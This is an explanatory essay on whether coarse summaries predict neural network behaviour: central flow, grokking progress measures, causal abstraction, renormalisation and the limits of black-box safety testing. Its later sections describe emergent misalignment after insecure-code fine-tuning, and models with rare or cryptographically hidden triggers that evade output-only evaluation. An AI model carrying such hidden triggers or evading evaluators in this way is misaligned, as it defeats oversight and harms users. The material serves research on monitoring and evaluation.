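Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent, gradient flow and the central flow from the same starting weights and measured the distances between them. In the vision-transformer run, gradient descent moved far from gradient flow after the sharpness reached 200, but stayed close to the central flow. Briefly at the start, the central flow was farther from gradient descent than gradient flow was, because the central flow holds the sharpness down immediately, while gradient descent does so only after its oscillations have grown.

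The swings in each unstable direction looked erratic, but the central flow also predicted their variance. Across six types of network, its predictions for individual inputs generally matched those of gradient descent.

Gradient flow fails because it leaves out the oscillations. It evaluates the gradient at their average value, x = 0, which gives ∇L(w̄). The averaging theorem for slow-fast systems requires averaging the gradient itself, which gives an extra term. With the central flow, an observer needs only the variance of the fast motion, since the order and exact size of the swings hardly matter. The observer doesn't have to record the variance separately, because the formula for σ² uses only the loss and sharpness at the average weights. The average weights are therefore nearly enough to determine how they will change next.

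A related test used a summary that leaves out a slower-changing quantity. RMSProp, a widely used training method, keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradients and takes smaller steps where ν is large. Its central flow tracks both the weights and ν. Cohen and colleagues also tried a simpler version that tracks only the weights, by assuming ν settles instantly. This version accurately predicted how fast the loss was falling at a given moment, but it followed the training path only tolerably over moderate periods, and less well than the full version.

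However, the central flow averages weights over time, not behaviour, and it keeps a separate value for every weight, so it has as many variables as the network itself. The loss curve that most developers watch also averages over examples, leaving a single number at each step. The central flow's success is therefore no evidence that the loss curve can be predicted from its own values alone. The theory also doesn't identify which weights would produce harmful behaviour. It treats the loss as a black box, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't explain how holding down the sharpness affects what the network learns.

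### Two quantities in one loss curve

The theory does help with reading a loss curve. Training software usually displays a smoothed curve, and at the edge of stability its height is approximately

L(w) + σ²/η,

where L(w) is the loss at the average weights. The second part arises because the actual weights are always somewhere up the sides of the valley.

Suppose η is 0.01, the smoothed loss is 0.30 and σ² is 0.0005. The swings contribute 0.05, so the loss at the average weights is 0.25. If σ² then doubles, the smoothed loss rises to 0.35 even though the loss at the average weights is still 0.25. An engineer who saw only the smoothed curve could wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

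Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises, and they call it a hidden progress metric. Computing the central flow takes a lot of compute, but an engineer can instead measure the loss at a running average of the weights, which takes little. Like the loss, the squared size of the gradient can be misleading when measured at the actual weights. Most of that gradient moves the weights back and forth across the valley, and these movements cancel out over time, so a large gradient needn't mean that the network is changing quickly.

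Individual predictions also fluctuate at the edge of stability, so a test of one saved version of the network may measure a prediction at the top or bottom of a swing. Averaging results from several versions saved close together in training would reduce this error, but would also hide a harmful answer that appears in only one of them.

### Three timescales

The derivation by Cohen and colleagues is informal and relies on experiments for support. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for conditions in which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with steep sides, h is a gentle slope along its floor, and ε is small. If k counts training steps, three timescales appear:

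| Timescale | What changes | Typical number of steps if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| k | The weights jump from one side of the valley to the other | 1 |
| √ε·k | The swings and the sharpness rise and fall together | 100 |
| ε·k | The average weights move along the valley | 10,000 |

As ε shrinks, the path approaches the central flow, and σ² is the average of the squared swings over one rise and fall. The "local average" that Cohen and colleagues left undefined therefore means precisely an average over the middle timescale.

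Berthier matches terms of the same order in ε, but he does not prove that the expansion converges or bound the error. He describes his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. He also has to assume that the slow path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and constructs a case where this fails.

In the example with two weights, suppose y starts at 5 and x is small. Every step makes x smaller until y reaches 6.67, and then x starts to grow again. If nothing else disturbs x, it doesn't return to its original size until y is about 8.7, nearly 700 steps after y crossed the threshold. This is the same kind of delay as in the earlier slow-fast example.

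Berthier ran a similar example with an extra cubic term. The sharpness stayed above the threshold for a long time, and when the swings returned, they were so strong that the run diverged. With a slight slope across the valley, x never got so close to zero, and the central flow was accurate again. He conjectures that the prediction needs some such disturbance, which could also come from noise or rounding errors. Ordinary training has plenty of both, so this failure is probably rare.

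### Models that keep more detail

Other researchers have proposed models that average over less. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, treat two consecutive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod, and track the rod's midpoint and extent. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, tracks the centre of the swings, their direction u and their size x. The size follows the equation

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

with time scaled so that one training step lasts η. The swings grow when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrink when it is below, so the model doesn't have to assume that the sharpness stays at 2/η. That follows from the equations.

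Both models average out the individual jumps but keep the rise and fall of the swings, which the central flow discards. The difference matters most when a run first reaches the edge of stability. The sharpness then overshoots the threshold of 2/η and the loss spikes, whereas in the central flow the sharpness stops at 2/η. An engineer needs this detail to predict when a run will become unstable, but may not need it to predict where the weights will be in 10,000 steps.

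Berthier notes that the newer, more detailed models have so far improved only slightly on the central flow's forecasts, because they produce the right kind of fluctuation but often with the wrong size or timing. The original Rod Flow also failed to reproduce the start of the edge of stability, but its inventors have since corrected this.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, tested whether the central flow is a time average of the rod flow. They trained a small network in which two directions had reached the threshold. At any moment the rod points in one direction, but it turns over time. They averaged its extent over longer and longer periods and compared the result with the central flow's covariance matrix. The normalised distance between the two fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps. The effective number of directions rose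 from 1 to 1.67, compared with 1.70 in the central flow. In this network, averaging the rod flow over 250 steps almost exactly reproduced the central flow.

### Where the averages stop working

Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow's error grows faster at higher learning rates, and that large spikes can make its predictions inaccurate. The flow is also less accurate for networks with abrupt changes in slope, such as those that use the common ReLU function. It is often less accurate with cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for language models, than with squared error.

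The experiments used small networks because the calculation takes a lot of computation. The researchers expect the results to hold for larger networks, since the edge of stability looks much the same at larger scales, but nobody has checked this at the size of a commercial language model.

The main gap is stochastic training. Developers normally compute each gradient from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set, which adds noise at every step. Cohen and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the weights then oscillate around any smooth path. They leave open whether an equation could still predict quantities such as the loss or the network's outputs. The original work also didn't cover momentum, a standard technique that carries over part of the previous step. Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for momentum methods, including Adam, which developers use for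 most language models, but their equations still start from the gradient of the loss over the whole training set.

For small networks trained on all their data at once, an averaged description can replace the step-by-step dynamics, at least for predicting the path of the weights. There is no comparable support for the output curves that developers rely on, and a small network that learned arithmetic is an example of how misleading those curves can be.

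### A flat test curve during grokking

Sometimes a network learns its training examples perfectly, does no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly gets the new ones right. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Anyone watching only the accuracy curves would have seen no change for thousands of steps.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and applied weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

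By studying the finished network, they found that it had learned to add by rotation. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few values of k called key frequencies. It then combines the angles for a and b with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its counterpart for sines. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score roughly proportional to the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the key frequencies. For the correct answer every cosine is 1. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so if we weight them equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is too high by one scores about −2.

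Once they knew the mechanism, they defined two progress measures to look for it in earlier versions of the network. The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the network's scores, so it falls as the rotation method gets better. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for answers it had memorised.

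They divided training into three phases, measured in passes through the training data:

| Phase | Passes | Ordinary curves | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Restricted loss keeps falling |

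The mechanism had therefore been forming for about 8,000 passes before it was visible in the test curve. It had little effect on test answers at first because the memorised part of the network still interfered with them. During cleanup, weight decay removed that part, and the test loss dropped.

The accuracy curves are not closed in the sense used earlier. The network looks the same on both curves after 2,000 passes and after 9,000, but only the second network is close to a sudden change. An observer with the two progress measures could tell them apart, much as an observer who could distinguish A1 from A2 in the three-state chain could predict harm.

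### Whether a better output measure would have shown it

An outsider could have seen the change coming from the network's outputs alone. Nanda and colleagues compute both progress measures from the scores that the network gives to the possible answers, which requires no access to activations or weights. The warning does not show up in accuracy, which depends only on whether the highest-scoring answer is correct.

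A simplified calculation shows how much information an accuracy figure can leave out. Suppose the network gives each of the 113 answers a random score with a standard deviation of 1, and a new mechanism adds g to the correct answer's score. The test set is the 8,938 pairs left out of training.

| Advantage of the correct answer, g | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8% |
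| 5 | 99% |

At g = 0.05, the rise in accuracy is about as large as the sampling error, so nobody would notice it. But the average gap between the correct score and the others has a sampling error of about 0.011, and an advantage of 0.05 is almost five times that. Someone tracking the average gap would detect the mechanism long before someone tracking accuracy, and measuring the gap requires no knowledge of how the mechanism works.

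The real network was harder to read because its errors on test pairs came from memorisation rather than independent noise. The ordinary test loss, which also uses the scores, stayed flat during circuit formation, so replacing accuracy with loss would not have been enough. The output measures that worked required the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues had to find by looking inside the finished network.

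This limits the result's value as an early warning. The progress measures could help someone who trains a similar network and expects the same mechanism, if they can identify the new run's frequencies early enough. They wouldn't help with a mechanism that nobody has studied. Grokking in this experiment was also an improvement, on a task with a known correct answer for every input. A developer worried about a harmful change often has neither a full list of inputs nor a score that defines the harm.

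### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This can change much more than they intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code.

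The training loss may not reveal this, because it measures only how well the model predicts the insecure code. It would fall in much the same way whether or not the model's answers to other questions were getting worse. This failure is more basic than the one in grokking because the curve doesn't include the questions where the hazard lies, so smoothing or rescaling it can't help.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied how the change develops. They produced the effect in much smaller models, and in one case trained only a tiny add-on that pushes the model's activations in a single direction. That direction turned sharply during a short stretch of training, and they linked the turn to a sudden change in the model's behaviour.

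Arnold and Lörch tested better output measures in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They compared the whole distribution of a model's answers at different points in fine-tuning, and used a language model to judge the answers on properties described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity. These measures revealed the transition and showed which aspects of the answers had changed. But even by these measures, the behaviour changed only after the size of the gradient, a quantity internal to the training process, had peaked.

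That peak would make a poor alarm by itself, because the gradient can also spike from ordinary instability at the edge of stability, and a peak doesn't indicate whether the model is learning something harmful. A developer could instead treat the peak as an early but vague sign, then save the current version and test it more thoroughly to get more specific evidence.

How much the delay matters depends on when the model can first do harm. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant on old customer conversations, a bad change does no damage until the shop releases the new version. Testing that version on a broad set of unrelated questions before release is early enough, as long as the harm shows up in its answers. If 1% of its answers are harmful, 300 independent questions have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The earlier internal sign would mainly save computing time. It would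 be much more useful if the model could act on real systems during training, because the harm could then happen before anyone had tested the finished version.

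## Testing a coarse description by intervention

Operators keep changing a system after they have learned to monitor it. They fine-tune the model, rewrite its instructions or open it to customers in another country. A summary that predicted the old behaviour well may then fail to predict the new.

Suppose the shop finds a number z in its assistant's activations that was high in nearly every past conversation where the assistant refused a fraudulent refund. The assistant may be using z to decide, or z may only respond to the word "urgent", which most fraudsters happened to write, while the assistant decides on other grounds. Both explanations fit the old logs, but once fraudsters stop writing "urgent", z is useful only if the assistant uses it to decide. To find out in advance, an engineer can perform an intervention, which means changing z partway through the computation and seeing whether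 the decision changes.

### Intervening before or after summarising

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test. It compares a network with a simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it. Beckers and Halpern published the basic definitions in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues later adapted them to neural networks. Let τ be a rule that converts a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω convert each intervention I on the network into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention,

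τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I).

The engineer must get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then summarise the outcome, or summarise the network first and then intervene on the summary.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't locate the algorithm's variables inside the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

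The strength of the test also depends on which interventions it allows. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), a table of a network's inputs and outputs already counts as a causal abstraction with two variables. The table gives the right output for a changed input, but it can't predict the effect of changing an activation or a weight. An auditor with black-box access can test only this table.

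### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, a, b and c. An engineer thinks that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this idea with two inputs:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 1, 9), and record the activations that supposedly hold s, which is 5 here.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which s is 3 and the normal answer is 6.
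3. During the base run, replace the activations that supposedly hold s with the recorded ones, and let the network finish.

The engineer's algorithm gives 5 + 3 = 8 after the same swap. If the network also answers 8, the engineer's idea has passed one test. A wrong answer can be informative too:

| Answer after the swap | What the swapped activations probably held |
|---|---|
| 8 | a + b |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |
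| 9 | Only a |
| 14 | The whole sum |
| 15 | a + c |

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer after the swap, so agreement on 930 of 1,000 pairs is an accuracy of 93%. The two inputs in each pair should have different partial sums. If the source were (2, 1, 7), s would be 3 in both runs, and the answer would be 6 whether the swapped activations held a + b or had no effect on the answer.

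Outputs alone can't replace this test. Suppose two networks each add two internal units and output a + b + c correctly for every input. The units hold a + b and c in the first network, and a + c and b in the second. If later training sets the first unit to zero in both, the first network answers 3 on (1, 2, 3) and the second answers 2. An observer with a complete record of past outputs couldn't have predicted which network would give which answer.

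Real networks usually spread a variable over many activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the space of activations and swaps only the part that lies along them. If the rows of Q are these directions, and r_base and r_source are the activations in the two runs, the new activations are

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source.

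For example, suppose the variable is the sum of two activations, which are (3, 1) in the base run and (8, 4) in the source run. The swap changes the sum from 4 to 12 but leaves the difference at 2, so the new activations are (7, 5). The method adjusts Q until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied whether a variable that passes this test on ordinary prompts helps to predict what a model does on unusual ones. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tried to predict whether each of its answers was correct.

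One of the five tasks was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". The correct answer is Ana, and the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The other four were judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

The main method, counterfactual simulation, starts from prompts that the model answered correctly. For a new prompt, it copies the activations that hold the key variable into several of those earlier runs. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name mentioned, each earlier run should now produce the first name in its own prompt. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be correct. Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a classifier to recognise the variable's possible values and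 treats low confidence as a sign of a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the probabilities the model gave to its own answer, and with linear probes trained to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Each test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On ordinary prompts, no method was best on every task. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.999 on the sentence task, compared with 0.935 for the model's probabilities. On the exam questions, it scored 0.785 and the model's probabilities scored 0.810.

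They then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task itself the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Four of the results were:

| Task and change | Model's own probabilities (best version) | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Sentences, new language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
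| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instructions, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. A summary can fail badly when the inputs change. On the sentence task, the last-token probe's AUROC fell from 0.822 for ordinary prompts to 0.444 for rephrased ones, which is worse than chance.

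The gains in the currency test also depended on the version of counterfactual simulation used. The version that first extracts the answer from the model's text scored 0.856, while the version that uses only the probabilities of the first few tokens scored 0.624, no better than the baselines. Every prediction requires several extra runs of the model, and someone must first propose the algorithm. For the exam questions, the researchers could use only the shared multiple-choice format, because nobody knows how the model works out answers in subjects as different as law and algebra.

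Higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally meant better predictions, but this did not hold near 100%. Some variables in early layers passed almost every swap but still predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. An operator would have to choose a variable whose value is wrong when the behaviour is wrong.

These experiments also predict correctness rather than harm. If the shop's assistant pays a fraudster because it treats a false claim as true, it may use the same mechanism as when it pays an honest customer. Counterfactual simulation would then give the harmful payment a high score.

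### When almost any algorithm passes

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a basic objection to causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Before swapping anything, the engineer has to choose a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables. The researchers proved that if this map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task.

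The main assumption is that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activations and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, it can produce new activations that make the network give the required answer. The proof also assumes that such activations exist in every layer. The map is then performing the computation that the engineer attributes to the network.

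The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task at all. With flexible maps, untrained language models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on a version of the sentence task. In a model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

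*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to an older problem in philosophy. If the definition of "implementing a computation" is loose enough, nearly any physical system implements nearly any computation. The theorem applies even when the definition includes causal requirements, which philosophers had assumed would rule this out.

One reply is to allow only linear maps, as distributed alignment search does. In the experiments with the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always.

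Another reply is that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. This is a good reason to test maps on new inputs, but those inputs must differ in kind from the training data, because the maps for untrained models were already perfect on held-out pairs. Changing the language or the currency, as Huang and colleagues did, is a harder test. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also notes that the data used to learn an abstraction affect how well it generalises.

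Linear maps can also mislead. Take the network whose units hold h₁ = a + c and h₂ = b, and add a third unit, h₃ = a, which nothing else in the network reads. Now rearrange the three units into

z₁ = h₂ + h₃, z₂ = h₁ − h₃, z₃ = h₃.

Here z₁ equals a + b and z₂ equals c. The network's answer, h₁ + h₂, always equals z₁ + z₂, so swapping z₁ gives the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the network adds a and c first and never uses a + b. If the engineer deletes the idle unit, the network's answers without interventions stay the same, but no map can recover a + b any longer.

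Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a trained model in *Parasite Features*. Llama 3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, which needs a carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotating the activations hadn't been enough to find such a variable, but the researchers used a slightly more flexible linear map and found one that could control the tens digit.

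However, removing the two directions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore seems not to need those two directions for addition, although it could also be compensating for their loss. The map had probably combined a direction that differs between the two kinds of sum with an unrelated one that changes the answer.

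Researchers disagree about how much it matters if a swap works through directions the network normally ignores. Makelov and colleagues warned about such swaps in 2024, and Wu and colleagues replied that using these directions doesn't by itself make an explanation false. *Parasite Features* responds that any two directions that meet a few mild conditions will pass the test, even if they represent unrelated things. A pass is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it becomes much stronger if the same map fails on an untrained network and removing the supposed variable damages the behaviour it explains.

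### Renormalisation

Causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm to test, and nobody has one for most of what a large model does. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for coarse descriptions with renormalisation, a method from physics for finding which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour. Coarse-graining removes the finest details, for instance by averaging over them, and rescaling then changes the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one. Physicists repeat these two steps and watch which properties grow.

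The shop's refunds are a simple example. Each refund has an error x, the amount by which it differs from the correct refund, measured in standard deviations. We assume these errors are independent. Coarse-graining adds the errors in pairs, and rescaling divides each total by √2 to keep the variance at 1. After ten rounds, each number covers 1,024 refunds.

| Property of the errors | Each round multiplies it by | Ten rounds multiply it by |
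|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Excess kurtosis (heaviness of the tails) | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Physicists call properties relevant if they grow, irrelevant if they shrink and marginal if they stay the same. An average overpayment of 0.1 standard deviations is hardly noticeable in a single refund but grows to 3.2 after ten rounds, while the detailed shape of the distribution almost disappears. Someone who monitors only large totals can therefore ignore the shape, but someone worried about one enormous refund can't, because that risk is in the tail of the distribution. Greenspan and colleagues stress that relevance always depends on the scale and the quantity the observer cares about.

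Neural networks don't have a natural scale, such as distance, as physical systems usually do, so researchers would first have to find one. Candidates include the length of text over which a pattern persists and the size of the patterns in a network's activations. Some existing tools have an adjustable resolution. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Giving it more features can split a general "scientist" feature into separate ones for Einstein and Turing.

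### Separation of scales

The guarantee that Greenspan and colleagues want is called separation of scales. Suppose a scheme keeps the details r and discards the details q, and let X be a quantity that matters for safety. The strictest version of the guarantee is

|X(r, q) − X(r, q′)| ≤ ε

for all possible values q and q′ of the discarded details. If X is the probability that the assistant pays a fraudulent claim and ε is 0.001, ignoring q can change the estimate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. This would hold even for rare values of q that never appeared in testing, which is why the guarantee would be so valuable for monitoring. An average error can't provide it, since it can be tiny even when one rare value of q is disastrous. Greenspan and colleagues think that a weaker, probabilistic version is a more realistic goal.

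A scheme can lose X if it orders details along a scale that doesn't match how the network works, removes too much, or measures relevance by the wrong quantity. Physicists also know of "dangerously irrelevant" details, which shrink at every round but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

Sometimes a coarse description is accurate but hard to use. In the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down, a simple way of removing some magnets leaves an exact description of the rest, but one in which distant magnets affect each other directly. Physicists can drop these long-range effects, but the predictions are then no longer exact.

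A coarse description can also look complete because it leaves out the information it fails to explain. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows this with a model neuron that has six inputs on two branches. The neuron fires with a probability of 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all on. A simple model that only adds up separate effects captures 55% of the available information about firing when given the six inputs, 81.3% when given a summary of each branch, and 98.9% when given a single summary of the whole cell. But the total available information falls at each step, so the last figure is a large share of a smaller amount. Dehghani calls overlooking this the denominator trap. An operator told that a summary explains 99% of a system's behaviour should ask what total that percentage refers to.

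### Results on real networks

Greenspan and colleagues describe their proposal as a research agenda and acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about which methods will carry over from physics. They expect only an analogy with physical systems, and say that guarantees in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones. They want researchers to build a toy network in which renormalisation demonstrably works, and then a general tool for real models, but they leave both to future work.

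Some of the reviewed research applies to real data. One method removes patterns that a network has too few examples to learn and treats them as extra noise. It predicts how the average error falls as the amount of training data grows for many real datasets. However, it applies to Gaussian processes, which describe certain networks in the limit of infinite width. Other results cover untrained networks or networks with only linear layers.

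For trained language models, the best evidence so far comes from interventions, which have improved predictions of a model's mistakes on unfamiliar prompts in narrow tasks with known correct answers. A shop that wanted to use interventions against fraud would first have to find the variable its assistant uses to decide whether to trust a customer, then show that this variable still controls the decision after the next round of fine-tuning.

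## Harmful behaviour that testing rarely samples

Few developers can find and verify such a variable, so most test the system by running it on many inputs and counting the harmful outputs. That count can be zero for a dangerous system if the harm depends on a trigger, a condition that rarely occurs in testing.

### What a clean record proves

Let ε be the probability that a single test contains the trigger. If the tests are independent, m of them meet the trigger at least once with probability

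1 − (1 − ε)^m.

A 95% chance of meeting it takes about 3/ε tests, because (1 − ε)^m is close to e^(−εm), and e^(−3) is about 5%.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the shop's conversations contains a phrase that makes the assistant refund any order, so ε = 10⁻⁵. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has a 9.5% chance of seeing the phrase, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The shop's customers have 100,000 conversations a day, so the phrase comes up about once a day.

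If 10,000 random tests produce no harmful conversations, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At the shop's volume, that still allows up to 30 harmful conversations a day. The clean tests are also weak evidence against this particular trigger. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the assistant had the trigger should still think it 47.5% likely after all 10,000.

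If the phrase triggers the harmful behaviour only one time in ten, the rate of harm falls to 10⁻⁶ and the developer needs 3 million tests. The developer needs even more if reviewers overlook some of the harm.

These figures also assume that the tests are a random sample of real conversations, which is often false. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers rarely test in snow and somebody then drives only in a snowy region. For the shop's assistant, the trigger might be any message in Portuguese. Such messages are almost absent from the tests, but they make up half of all messages once the shop expands into Brazil, so the trigger's probability in use, δ, is then 1/2.

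### Two models with the same test record

Srivastava's single-author preprint calculates how much this can mislead an evaluator who sees only outputs. It compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the trigger is present. Each conversation is scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and L is the difference in average score between conversations with the trigger and those without it. In use, the two models' average harm differs by at least δL. The evaluator runs m random tests on one of the models, without knowing which, and must estimate its average harm in use.

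1. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test contains the trigger, and the two models produce the same record.
2. The evaluator then has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The true values are at least δL apart, so no estimate can be close to both.

Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the models, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

With δ = 0.5 and L = 1, the true harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the other. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound depends on the number of tests like this:

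| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

The bound can be doubled. Any estimate's distances from 0 and δL add up to at least δL, so when the two models' records match, the average error over the models is at least δL/2. This raises the bound to 0.23 for 10,000 tests. An evaluator who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25 on either model, so the 10,000 tests can reduce the average error by at most about 0.02.

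The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist, but Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. The theorem also covers only evaluators who choose their tests at random, whereas a sensible evaluator would hear about the Brazilian expansion and write some tests in Portuguese.

Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier answers. With the same numbers, it is about 0.000002. The bound is so small because the proof places the trigger at random, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in testing. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that an evaluator who searches actively must miss a common harm. Another theorem in the paper shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose trigger is present in every real use, but which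 no evaluator with realistic computing power could tell from a safe model by its outputs.

### Internal access or better data?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box evaluator, who uses a probe to detect whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the share of trigger cases that the probe flags, plus the share of other cases that it passes, minus 1. To estimate the harm to within an error a, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough according to the paper to have

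m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²a²)

samples from real use and as many from testing. The trigger's rarity in testing, ε, has disappeared from the formula, so internal access seems to have removed the problem.

But under the paper's rules, only the white-box evaluator may use samples from deployment, not the output-only evaluator. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both kinds of case (so γ = 0.8), with a = 0.1 and η = 5%, the formula requires about 15,400 samples of each kind. If allowed to sample from deployment, an evaluator with no probe could average the observed harm over random conversations. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava also uses, 185 conversations are enough for the same guarantee.

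The first figure is sufficient but probably larger than necessary, so it doesn't follow that probes make the job harder. But the white-box method in this theorem still has to observe how harmful the outputs are, so the probe isn't what overcomes the limit. The method needs those observations because it combines the trigger's frequency with the average harm in flagged and unflagged cases.

The proof also has gaps. It estimates the harm in trigger cases from test samples as if all of them were informative, but 15,400 tests would contain the trigger only 0.15 times on average if ε is 10⁻⁵. The correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong in general. If harm occurs in exactly the 10% of conversations that contain the trigger, the true harm rate is 10%, but the paper's formulas give 1.2% for the 90% probe, even with unlimited data from real use. That error looks fixable by including the trigger's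 frequency in the formula, but the theorem doesn't hold as written.

A fair comparison would give both evaluators the same data. Internal access might still help in two cases that Srivastava's theorem doesn't cover: when a probe can detect a hidden trigger that no test has set off, and when the harm doesn't show in the outputs until much later.

### When more tests don't help

If ε is greater than zero, however small, enough random tests will eventually meet the trigger. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers the case where ε is zero. A property is identifiable if no two systems that differ in it would produce the same data. Santos-Grueiro argues that a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended norms in every situation, isn't identifiable from its behaviour in tests.

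The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that models can respond to cues that differ between testing and use, and that two possible models act identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. No analysis of the test results can therefore tell these two models apart, however many times the evaluator repeats the tests.

The third assumption contains nearly the whole conclusion, so the argument depends on whether that assumption holds for the models developers train. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and notes that it holds only if no constraints fix behaviour outside the tests. If the training method made the second kind of model very unlikely, a clean record would be much stronger evidence.

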